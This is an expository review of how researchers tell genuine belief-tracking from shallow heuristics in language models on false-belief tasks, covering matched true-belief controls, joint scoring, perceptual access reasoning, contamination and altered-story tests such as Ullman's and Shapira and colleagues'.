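# Control Conditions and Counterfactual Designs for Telling Mindreading from Heuristics in Language Models

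## The false-belief test and the explanations that compete over it

Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to work out what another agent perceived, knows, believes or wants, and to use this to predict what the agent will do. Psychologists test for it mostly with the false-belief task, which they designed for children. In the task, a character in a story believes something untrue, and the subject has to predict what the character will think or do. In the early 2020s researchers began giving written versions to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and the larger models often answered correctly. Researchers disagree about what a right answer shows. The model may have represented the character's belief, or it may have used a heuristic, a rule that picks the right answer from features of the text without representing anyone's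 belief.

### Maxi's chocolate and the tube of Smarties

The belief in these stories has to be false, because correctly predicting what someone with a true belief will do doesn't require considering that belief. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on a 1978 paper about chimpanzees. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and someone comes looking for food. An onlooker who predicts that the person will try the basket may have considered what the person believes, or only where the chocolate is. If the person is wrong about where the chocolate is, these two methods give different predictions.

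In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built an experiment on an unexpected-transfer story, which Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) retell in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is out of the room, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard (the start location), although the chocolate is now in the drawer (the end location).

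Wimmer and Perner tested when children can keep track of another person's false belief while knowing the facts themselves. According to their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the object's original location in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because the 4- to 6-year-olds had forgotten where the object started in only about a fifth of their errors. Wellman and colleagues, who pooled 178 studies, report that 3-year-olds typically name the chocolate's current location rather than answering at random. This is what one would expect of a child who predicts from the facts alone.

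The other standard story is about a container, which in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) was a tube of Smarties, a sweet that every British child knows. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) gives the procedure. The experimenter shows the child the closed tube and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties." The experimenter opens the tube, shows the child that it holds pencils, closes it and asks what the child had thought was inside at the beginning. About 70% of 3-year-olds say pencils.

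Perner and colleagues tested three more mundane explanations for why 3-year-olds fail the false-belief test: they forget the essential facts, they don't grasp the normal expectation (Smarties tubes hold Smarties), or they misunderstand the question. Younger 3-year-olds still failed even when they remembered the facts and the experimenters had tried to clear up the other two difficulties. Perner and colleagues concluded that these children could not yet assign conflicting truth values to a proposition, as when "there are Smarties in the tube" is false but someone believes it.

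A common variant asks about another person's belief. The child finds candies in a crayon box and has to say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in there. Written versions for language models follow this form. In one that the psychologist Michal Kosinski used, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see into it, and reads the label, so Sam should believe that it contains chocolate. These are called unexpected-contents stories.

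### Two ways to put the question to a model

The simplest way to test a model is to ask for a written answer and mark it right or wrong. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists the usual formats, including multiple choice, short answers and sentence completion. This method works with any model that produces text and yields one mark per story.

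The other way uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote a set of transfer stories for this purpose. In one of them Sean puts a book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for something to eat, and while he is gone Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean returns and wants to read on. The last sentence breaks off before the location: either "Sean thinks the book is in the", which names the belief, or "Sean goes to get the book from the", which names only an action. The researchers then read off the probabilities of "box" and "basket" and compute the log odds:

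log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

A positive value means that the model gives the start location a higher probability than the other location. In a made-up example, "box" gets a probability of 0.60 and "basket" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. The log odds are ln(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39. If Sean instead watches Anna move the book, the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.45, and the log odds ln(0.30/0.45), or about −0.41. Both signs are correct, and the difference between the two values, 1.79, measures how much the change in the story shifted the model's prediction. If a location consists of several tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), the researchers add up their log probabilities.

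This can reveal an effect that does not show up when answers are marked right or wrong. A model with log odds of 2.0 for "box" on the first version and 1.2 on the second would favour "box" both times and score 50%, the same as chance, even though the change in what Sean knows shifted its log odds in the right direction.

Trott and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 192 passages and got similar results with two methods. The model favoured the right location in 74.5% of the passages, and got 73.4% right when it had to produce the word itself. Human readers scored 82.7%, after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the same passages through 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 14 of them, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character knew.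 The best models also scored 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. The sample included no closed frontier models, so it supports no conclusions about the frontier models of late 2026.

### What could produce the right answer

On the mindreading explanation a model gets to "box" by way of Sean:

events → what Sean perceived → what Sean believes → where Sean will look

Sean saw the book go into the box, but he was in the kitchen when it was moved to the basket. He therefore believes it is still in the box, and since he wants it, he will go there. A model that predicts this is mindreading only if it represents Sean's belief separately from the book's real location and uses that representation to make the prediction.

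Heuristics leave the belief out. The main candidates are easy to write down as rules:

- First-mention rule: answer with the location that the story mentions first.
- Last-mention rule: answer with the location that the story mentions last.
- Absence rule: if the character leaves, answer with the start location, and otherwise with the end location.
- "Thinks" rule: if the test sentence contains "thinks", answer with the location where the object is not.
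- Familiar-story rule: if the text resembles a well-known false-belief story, finish it the way that story finishes.

All of these rules except the last-mention rule correctly complete "Sean thinks the book is in the" with "box". The first-mention rule gives "box" because the story mentions the box before the basket, and the absence rule does so because Sean left the room. The "thinks" rule gives "box" because the book is really in the basket. The familiar-story rule gives it because, in the widely used Sally and Anne version of Maxi's story, Sally looks for the object where she left it, even though Anne has moved it. The last-mention rule fails only because of word order, and would have passed if Anna had moved the book "to the basket from the box". So at least four rules that don't represent anyone's belief can pass a story of the kind that 3-year-olds fail. An even simpler rule works for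 the popcorn bag, which is to answer with the word on the label.

Evidence suggests that cues of this sort shift real models' probabilities without acting as strict rules. GPT-3 leaned towards the start location when the story mentioned that location first, but which location came last made no reliable difference. It also leaned towards the start location after "thinks" and towards the end location after "goes to get". In 2026 Trott and colleagues found the same lean after "thinks", on average, across their 41 models. They suggest that it comes from ordinary usage. "Think" is a non-factive verb, meaning that it does not imply that what follows is true, and people may often say "John thinks" when they doubt what John thinks. But human readers also show this lean, about as strongly as a mid-range model. This is a reason for caution in treating a cue effect as proof of a heuristic, because a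 cue can sway a reader who is also tracking what John knows.

The familiar-story rule depends on contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that critics raised this objection to GPT-4's human-level scores on published tests, whose exact wording was probably in the model's training data. Trott and colleagues wrote new passages in 2022 for this reason, but this protection weakens once the passages are public. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) use the same 192 passages. The latter describes them as publicly accessible, so the training data of a model trained after their release may well include them.

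Some heuristics rely on general knowledge rather than the wording of the story. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne has gone. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens, and shuffling the sentences would not expose this heuristic.

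### Matching the answers and matching the computation

Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. He argued that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests do not measure it in people either. Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement since then comes from treating two questions as one: whether a model gives the answers that people give (behaviour-matching), and whether it reaches them by the computation that people use (computation-matching). For example, a model that has memorised a table of products matches people's answers in multiplication without having learned to multiply.

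Their reply to the dilemma is a thought experiment about a robot. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of an animal or a child and shows it a mirror. A subject passes as recognising itself if it reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but the engineer would be wrong to conclude that either the robot recognises itself or the test was never valid for people. The test can fail to measure self-recognition in this robot and still be valid for children, because they are not born with that rule.

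Hu and colleagues favour the computational view, but readers need not accept it. In 2022, Trott and colleagues described what they call the duck-test position, which holds that if passing a false-belief task is good evidence that infants and apes represent beliefs, it should be equally good evidence that a machine does. They contrasted it with a refusal to credit language models with such abilities whatever their behaviour, and endorsed neither position. The phrase "the same computation" is also imprecise. Hu and colleagues concede that it is unclear what would make activity spread across a network the same as a symbolic description of human thought.

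Telling mindreading from heuristics may require less than that. To count as mindreading, a model must represent Sean's belief, but it could do so in a form that no brain uses.

### Where the explanations predict different answers

Since behaviour is most of what researchers have to go on, they need to know which behaviour bears on the question. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives a short answer:

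odds after the answer = odds before × p(answer | mindreading) / p(answer | heuristic)

To allow for slips, we can assume that a model following either mindreading or the absence rule gives the predicted answer nine times in ten. Both predict "box" on Sean's story, so an answer of "box" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1 and doesn't change the odds of mindreading over the absence rule. Answers of "box" on forty more stories of the same kind wouldn't change those odds either, though they would count against pure guessing, which produces "box" only half the time. On a story where mindreading predicts "basket" and the absence rule predicts "box", a single answer of "basket" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. An observation helps distinguish two explanations only if they predict different answers, so even a high score on a long test can't distinguish them if they agree on every story.

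Dennett argued that a false belief separates mindreading from predicting behavior from the facts, the rival explanation that worried people who studied chimpanzees and small children. Nobody chose the false-belief test to separate mindreading from rules about word order or about who leaves the room.

In Trott and colleagues' true-belief version of Sean's story, Sean watches Anna move the book and only then goes to the kitchen. Mindreading predicts "basket". The first-mention rule still gives "box", and so does the absence rule, because Sean did leave. Both rules would therefore fail under joint scoring, which counts the pair of stories as passed only if both answers are right. But the absence rule gets both stories right if it is changed to "answer with the start location if the character was away during the move". Separating this revised rule from mindreading takes another story, for instance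 one in which Sean is in the kitchen during the move and Anna calls out to tell him about it.

A mindreader also works from observable events, so for any result someone can propose a rule that goes straight from the events to the behaviour. Researchers who study animal minds call this the "logical problem". Trott and colleagues adopt a reply from the philosopher Marta Halina, which is to vary the observable events widely. Closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head have little in common except that the agent does not see. A mindreader needs only that one idea to handle all three, while a rule-follower needs a separate rule for each. As cases are added, the rules become longer and less believable, though this does not refute every possible rule.

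Wrong answers should be interpreted more cautiously than right ones, because a story designed to separate two explanations may also be longer or require some physics. A model can fail on these extra demands even if it follows Sean's beliefs well enough. Bloom and German made this point about children, who have to keep track of two characters, remember both locations and notice that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. They argued that failing the task need not reveal much about a child's understanding of minds, but that passing it does. For language models, passing is that informative only on stories where the heuristics predict the wrong answer.

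## Matched true-belief stories

A true-belief control is a copy of a false-belief story with one fact changed so that the character ends up with a correct belief, as in the version where Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen. The objects, places and question stay the same, and the length stays as close as possible. If a model completes the original with "box" and the control with "basket", a rule that ignores the change can't explain both answers.

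*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) recounts that developmental psychologists introduced true-belief controls to interpret children's failures on false-belief tasks. A three-year-old who fails the false-belief story may just not be following the plot, but a child who passes the true-belief version evidently is following it. With language models, researchers mostly use the controls instead to check whether a success is evidence of mindreading.

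### Three ways to make John right

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) includes a transfer story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model has to complete "John will look for the cat in the", and the correct word is "basket".

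John's belief is false only because the cat is no longer in the basket and he neither saw Mark move it nor heard about the move afterwards. Kosinski removes these three conditions one at a time. In one control, John is in the room when Mark moves the cat. In another, Mark later calls John to say the cat is in the box, and John believes him. In both, the right answer is "box". In the third, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back, so John is right to look in the basket even though he saw none of this.

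The story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" also has matched true-belief versions. In these, Sam looks inside before reading the label, a cousin calls and tells her to ignore it, or the label is correct from the start.

Changing one fact in the story usually changes the text in several ways. The version with the phone call is two sentences longer than the original and mentions the box again near the end, so the last-mention rule gives the right answer. In the version where Mark puts the cat back, "basket" occurs six times and "box" once, so a model that tends to pick the more frequent word will do well. Such a model does less well when John watches the move, because "basket" is still slightly more frequent but the right answer is now "box". A cue that helps on one control tends to hurt on another, which is a good reason to write several controls for each story.

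Kosinski also wrote a reversed copy of every version, with the box and the basket swapped. A model that answers "basket" regardless of the story, perhaps because cats and baskets often appear together in ordinary text, gets one copy right and the other wrong.

### Scoring the pair

A test for mindreading needs both stories in a pair because a heuristic can pass either one alone. A model that always answers with the start location passes every standard false-belief story, while one that always reports where the object is now, as three-year-olds do, passes every story in which the character knows about the move.

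Strachan and colleagues (2024) encountered a one-sided test of this sort in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, beat the human participants only on their test of faux pas, which are remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, the advantage proved illusory. They suggest that LLaMA2 may have been biased towards attributing ignorance, which would produce correct answers whenever the speaker was in fact ignorant.

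Joint scoring uses both halves of a pair. The table gives the expected scores of four strategies on pairs in which the character misses the move in one story and watches it in the other.

| Strategy | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the start location | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Report where the object is | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
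| Guess between the two locations | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Track the belief, with a slip in one answer out of ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The average can't tell the two fixed rules from guessing. The joint score can, and it puts the fixed rules below a coin toss.

Adding versions makes it harder to pass by luck. If each answer is an independent guess between two options, the probability of getting all k versions right is (1/2)^k. That is 25% for two versions, about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. Guessing on forty tasks with eight versions each would produce an average of 0.16 passes.

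Requiring every answer to be correct also penalizes a model that tracks beliefs but sometimes slips. If it answers each prompt correctly with probability p and its slips are independent, it passes a task of k prompts with probability p^k. With p = 0.95, that is 90% for two prompts, 66% for eight and 44% for sixteen. So a high joint score is good evidence against simple rules, but a low one is ambiguous. Interpreting a low score requires the separate scores for each version, because a fixed rule makes all its errors on one version of the pair, while random slips occur on both.

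Comparing the log odds on the two stories is a graded form of the same test. It is easier to pass than joint scoring because a shift in the right direction counts even if one answer is still wrong.

### Forty tasks in eight versions

Kosinski's 2024 *PNAS* study is the best-known application of joint scoring to language models. It has forty tasks, half about containers and half about transfers. Each task consists of a false-belief story, its three true-belief controls and the reversed copies of all four. Each story has two prompts, one testing whether the model correctly identifies the object's location or the container's contents, and the other testing what it predicts about the character. A model solves a task only if it gets all sixteen prompts right.

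The models are now old. GPT-3-davinci-003, released in late 2022, and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, released a few months later, each solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks, for 75% overall.

The true-belief controls greatly lowered the older models' scores. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form, 60% when Kosinski revised the stories after reviewers' comments, and 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% after both changes.

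GPT-3-davinci-003's drop from 60% to 20% with the added controls doesn't by itself show that the model followed a heuristic such as "the character is always wrong", though Kosinski presents it roughly that way. Part of the drop is expected because more prompts give a model more chances to slip. Suppose the 60% already required correct answers to four prompts, two for the story and two for its reversal. If slips were independent, the model would pass all sixteen prompts about 13% of the time (0.6^4), which is below the 20% that Kosinski found. Similarly, a model that gets 90% of single prompts right, with slips scattered at random, would solve about 19% of the tasks. Real slips cluster, so these comparisons are only rough.

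GPT-4's result is easier to interpret, because high joint scores are hard to get with a simple rule. Always reporting the facts gives the right prediction about John in six of the eight transfer stories but solves no task. The revised absence rule from Sean's story ("answer with the start location if the character was away during the move") also gets six of eight, because it fails when Mark phones. The container tasks are less secure, because a two-branch rule passes all eight versions of the popcorn story: answer with the contents if Sam looks inside or someone tells her, and otherwise answer with the label. Almost all the container tasks also share the same prompt wording, whereas the transfer stories were too varied to use a shared wording. This may contribute to the gap between 90% and 60%, but we can't tell from the scores.

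Kosinski's comparison with six-year-olds uses figures from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. Those figures are for ordinary false-belief tasks, which children can pass without getting eight versions right, so in that respect the comparison is unfair to GPT-4. Many six-year-olds would probably do badly under Kosinski's scoring, because children of that age often fail the true-belief stories.

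In July 2025 *PNAS* published a critical letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025). They accept that Kosinski's controls address simple heuristics, but want researchers to examine other explanations before crediting models with theory of mind. The main one is explicit training. They think developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks, because those models improved so suddenly. They give no direct evidence of this, but predict that a model trained this way should find false beliefs where there are none whenever a story resembles the familiar ones, such as when the container is transparent.

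Kosinski offers a partial answer, arguing that even if the training data included similar tasks, a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt the memorised solutions to the controls and reversals. This argument is convincing if the model has memorised only false-belief stories, but less so if its training data also include true-belief controls, which have been available with their answers since Kosinski published his. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem they call "training away", in which companies keep using new test items to update closed models, which then look more capable even though the underlying computation stays the same.

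Pang and colleagues propose tasks with radically different patterns, rather than old patterns with new names and objects. That seems right, and the two-branch rule for the popcorn bag shows why. They also propose checking whether older models improve a lot without any tuning of the model, which they would take as a sign that patterns in the training data explain the scores. This test looks weaker, since a better prompt might also help a model use an ability it already has. They conclude only that it is premature to attribute theory of mind to language models, not that the models lack it.

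### "Whoever did not see it will get it wrong"

One rival explanation is harder to exclude than the rules about word order, because it does take account of what the character saw. It comes from research on children. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, argue that most children who pass the false-belief test before they start school don't yet understand beliefs. On this account the children reason with two rules:

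- Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who doesn't see it doesn't know.
- Someone who knows will act correctly, and someone who doesn't know will get it wrong.

The researchers call this perceptual access reasoning. It gives the right answer on Maxi's story. The child reasons that Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate, so he will get it wrong, and with only two places to look, the wrong one must be the cupboard. The child doesn't need to know what Maxi thinks about the cupboard. Fabricius and colleagues add that these children don't treat knowledge as persisting in memory. When a character leaves and comes back to two closed boxes, they reason that she doesn't know where the object is because she can't see it, even if she watched the move earlier.

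The next table shows what the candidate explanations predict for Kosinski's story about the cat. The last row adds a drawer, which his stories don't have.

| Story | Belief attribution | Reporting the facts | Revised absence rule | Perceptual access reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John misses the move | basket | box | basket | basket |
| John watches the move, then leaves and returns | box | box | box | basket |
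| John misses the move, but Mark tells him | box | box | basket | box |
| Mark takes the cat out and puts it back | basket | basket | basket | box |
| John misses the move, and there is also an empty drawer | basket | box | basket | basket or drawer |

The story in which Mark puts the cat back tests for perceptual access reasoning. John didn't see Mark move the cat or return it, so the two rules imply that he doesn't know where it is and will look in the box, which is the wrong answer. Kosinski's scoring counts a task as solved only if the model answers this version correctly, so GPT-4 can't have followed perceptual access reasoning consistently on the 60% of transfer tasks that it solved.

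Adding a third location tests the same thing within a single false-belief story. If a model infers only that John will look in the wrong place, it has no reason to choose the basket over the drawer. With n locations, a model using perceptual access reasoning picks the start location with probability 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for two locations, 1/2 for three and 1/3 for four. A model that attributes beliefs picks it every time.

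Fabricius and a colleague tried this with five-year-olds. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (Pesch, Semenov and Carlson, 2020) reports that 36% of the children failed with two options and 65% with three. These numbers roughly fit the theory. Suppose a share r of the children use perceptual access reasoning, and half of them pick the irrelevant option when there is one. Failures should then rise by r/2. They rose by 29 percentage points, so r would be 58%. Since 64% of the children passed with two options, only about 6% would have passed by attributing a belief.

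Other results make this estimate hard to trust. Pesch and colleagues cite a replication in which children did well with three options too. The researchers who ran it attributed the earlier failures to the questions, which made children answer yes or no to each option in turn. Fabricius and colleagues report in their own monograph that performance on three-option tasks varied widely with minor changes in procedure. A third option also gives children more to remember. Pesch and colleagues tested 85 four- and five-year-olds and found that working memory was related to performance on the three-option container task, so memory may explain some of the errors that look like perceptual access reasoning.

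The choice of wrong answer therefore matters. If people use perceptual access reasoning, the extra errors should name the empty drawer, which people should choose about as often as the basket, the right answer. Errors naming the box should not increase. If a longer story confuses people, both kinds of error should increase.

If the story mentions the drawer once and the basket four times, a language model may also give "drawer" a low probability for that reason alone. One remedy is to give the third location a part in the plot. In a version described in Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, Maxi's mother moves the chocolate again, to a green box, and young children name the blue and the red box, both now empty, equally often.

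Another remedy is to run the true-belief control as well and compare how the model divides its probability between the two empty places. Suppose the model gives "basket" 0.10 and "drawer" 0.05 when John watches the move. This ratio of 2 can't come from a false belief, because John knows where the object is. When he misses the move, the model gives "basket" 0.40 and "drawer" 0.20. The fourfold rise in "basket" looks like belief attribution, but the ratio is still 2, so the model has shifted towards "John will be wrong" without favouring the particular mistake his belief would lead to. If the values were instead 0.60 and 0.06 when he misses the move, the ratio would be 10, and its log would have risen by ln(10/2), or about 1.61.

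Even this result would be evidence only against perceptual access reasoning. The revised absence rule predicts that John will go to the basket regardless of the number of drawers, so the phone call is still needed to rule it out.

### Failing the easy half

Research on children shows that a failed true-belief control can have explanations other than a lack of mindreading.

If children first report the facts, then use perceptual access reasoning, and only later reason about beliefs, their scores on true-belief stories should start high, fall and then recover. Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010) predicted this pattern and found it on two true-belief tasks, in studies with 188 children reported in *True or False: Do Five-Year-Olds Understand Belief?* Several laboratories have since found the same pattern. Children under four usually pass, children who have just learned to pass false-belief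 tasks start failing, and they recover at around eight to ten. This counts against the usual view that children understand beliefs from about four.

The psychologist Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues think the true-belief question is an odd one to ask. Everyone has just watched the cat see the flower go into the other box, and now an adult asks where the cat will look. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True…*, explain that people don't normally discuss someone's perspective unless that person might be wrong. The child therefore takes the question as a sign of having missed something and looks for a mistake. Three-year-olds take the question literally and don't have this difficulty. In earlier experiments that Schidelko and Rakoczy review, the difficulty disappeared when the task needed no verbal question, or when the experimenter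 warned the child to expect a "baby question".

In 2025 Schidelko and Rakoczy tested this explanation against perceptual access reasoning with 165 children aged four to seven. In the basic story the cat watches the flower move from one box to another, leaves and comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look first. Children who had passed a false-belief task answered correctly only 20% of the time. The researchers then made two changes independently. To stop perceptual access reasoning from going wrong, they had the cat stay after the move, reminded the children that she had seen it, and dropped the word "first". To make the question less odd, they added a cow that had missed the move and asked about both animals. Either change alone brought the children above chance.

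The condition with the cow in which the cat still leaves and comes back can decide between the accounts. Reporting the facts gives the right answer for the cat and the wrong one for the cow. Perceptual access reasoning does the reverse, because it treats both animals as wrong about the flower when neither can see it at the end. Only belief attribution gives the right answer for both. The children answered both questions correctly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Their answers to the two questions were also positively correlated (0.62 in the first trial and 0.44 in the second), whereas perceptual access reasoning predicts a negative correlation.

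Fabricius disputed this in 2026. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) quotes his reanalysis, in which only the seven-and-a-half-year-olds, with a mean of 0.90, did as well as the pragmatic account predicts. The four-and-a-half-year-olds, at 0.55, did no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko object that he included children who had failed the initial false-belief task, who were more common among the youngest. Without those children, every age group got at least 75% right.

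The objection is fair, since the puzzle is about children who pass false-belief tasks. But splitting 165 children across four conditions and four age groups leaves about ten for each combination, and fewer once the researchers exclude those who failed. Rakoczy and Schidelko also concede that the analysis of this condition was exploratory, because their preregistration hadn't explained why it was decisive. They allow that children may understand beliefs from about four but sometimes fall back on the simpler rules.

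A language model could fail true-belief stories for a similar reason. People seldom write about where someone will look for an object unless that person might be mistaken, and a model trained on their texts may have learned this pattern. It could then lean towards "basket" in a story where John clearly knows the object is elsewhere, even if it also represents what John knows. Pesch and colleagues report a finding that children do worse on a true-belief question when it follows a false-belief one, but this order effect is easy to remove when testing models. Kosinski reset the models after each completion, so no earlier question could have suggested a trick.

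The experiment with the cow can be reused almost unchanged. John watches Mark move the cat, then leaves and comes back. His sister is out during the move, and the model is asked about each of them in separate prompts. If the model failed because the question was odd, its answers about John should improve once the sister's presence gives a reason to ask. If it lacks the concept of belief and relies on perceptual access reasoning, its answers about John should stay wrong, and the added character might make them worse by lengthening the story. Improvement would not rule out the revised absence rule, which also distinguishes John from his sister, so in some versions she should get a phone call telling her about the move.

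A researcher could also adapt the warning about the baby question and tell the model that some of the answers are obvious. This takes less work but is riskier, because a model might respond by reporting where the cat actually is. True-belief scores would then rise for the wrong reason, and false-belief scores would fall. A warning that removes only the confusion should raise the joint score.

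## Varying what a character could see or be told

In Kosinski's controls, John has a correct belief because he watches the move, because someone phones to tell him about it, or because the cat is put back. Other designs keep the familiar plot but change the character's perceptual access, meaning what he could see, hear or be told. For example, Mark still moves the cat while John is at school, but into a transparent box. A model that tracks John's beliefs should predict that he will see the cat when he walks in, whereas a model that finishes a memorised story should still predict that he will look in the wrong place, as Pang and colleagues expected for transparent containers.

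### Eight small changes to two stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered Kosinski's stories about the popcorn bag and the cat in four ways each. He gave them to GPT-3.5, which had done best on the originals at the time, and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. The table shows the results for prompts that explicitly mention a character's belief, such as "John thinks that the cat is in the".

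| Alteration | Mindreading predicts | A memorised story predicts | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | no pull from the label | chocolate | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend tells Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes it | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate, 87% |
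| Mark moves the cat from a glass chest to a transparent box | box | chest | chest, 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box | box | basket | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | box | basket | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket | basket, 99% |

GPT-3.5 gave the familiar answer all eight times. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. A machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably just memorised the small products.

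In all eight stories, the errors were weaker when the prompt didn't mention a belief, so the words "thinks" and "believes" may account for part of the failure. For the transparent bag, the model completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" with 58% probability. For the last story in the table, it completed "Mark will look for the cat in the" with "basket" at 54% and "box" at 43%. Trott and colleagues had found that "thinks" also made GPT-3 more likely to choose the start location.

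An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that the model answered "chocolate" for the transparent bag on the second prompt as well, but he later traced this to an accidental double space in the story. Since even spacing can change the answer, a single story in a single wording is weak evidence, whether the model passes or fails.

Another problem with the story in which Sam can't read is that neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is a correct answer. She can't see into the bag or understand the label, so she has no reason to believe the bag holds either one. A better test would swap the words, so that the label reads "popcorn" and the bag holds chocolate, and check whether the model's answer follows the label, which it shouldn't if the character can't read.

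In the other seven stories, the right answer also matches the facts. A model that always reports the facts would pass them all, so they are useful only when scored jointly with the original false-belief stories. A story in which Mark lies to John would avoid this problem. Suppose Mark phones John to say he will put the cat in the drawer, John believes him, and Mark puts it in the box. A model that tracks John's belief should answer "drawer", one that reports the facts should answer "box", and one that repeats the usual story should answer "basket".

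### Being told and being able to see

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's alterations into a larger test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) They altered each of Kosinski's stories in up to four ways. With the originals and some true-belief versions, this gave 110 multiple-choice items about containers and 73 about transfers.

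On the transfer stories, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right in the original versions and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object lay on the containers rather than in them. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations.

A score of zero is more informative than a score near 50%. A model that guessed because it couldn't follow the altered stories would get about half of them right, so something must have consistently led GPT-4 to choose the start location. It can't have been completing the memorised story regardless of what the character learned, because that would also have produced the start location after the phone call, where GPT-4 usually gave the right answer instead.

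GPT-4 could use what a character was told but not what a character would see on returning. The transparent box requires more inference, because the model has to work out that John will look, that he will see the cat, and that this will correct his belief. In Ullman's version of the phone call, Mark tells John the new location and in the next sentence John believes him, which comes close to stating John's belief.

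Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics, but they also mention two less damning influences. People tend to leave the obvious unsaid, which may lead a model to expect that somebody is wrong. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, so the models may assume that every detail in a prompt matters, including a label that Sam has no need to read.

### Auxiliary demands

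Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, later made the main objection to tests of this kind. Altered stories add auxiliary demands, which are requirements other than the ability being tested. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a model has to know what transparency is and apply this to what Sam can see. If it fails because it doesn't know what "transparent" means, the failure reveals little about mindreading. The multiplication example has the same weakness, since 213 × 261 takes more steps than 5 × 5 and someone who knows the method can still make a mistake.

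They also worry about what the added text implies. A child watching a puppet show can ignore whatever seems unimportant, but readers assume that a writer included each sentence for a reason. Hu and colleagues give the example of a transparent bag whose contents Sam can neither smell nor taste. Both facts are obvious, so a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned them and conclude that Sam must depend on the label. One of Shapira and colleagues' own items has a similar flaw. It describes the label on a hard drive as confusing before any character has seen it, which leads the reader to expect someone to be confused.

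Hu and colleagues note that the human participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* also did worse on altered stories of this sort, although the language models did significantly worse than the people. "Trivial" is therefore too strong a word for the alterations. The gap between people and models still needs explaining, but models should be judged against people's actual scores, which may be well below 100%.

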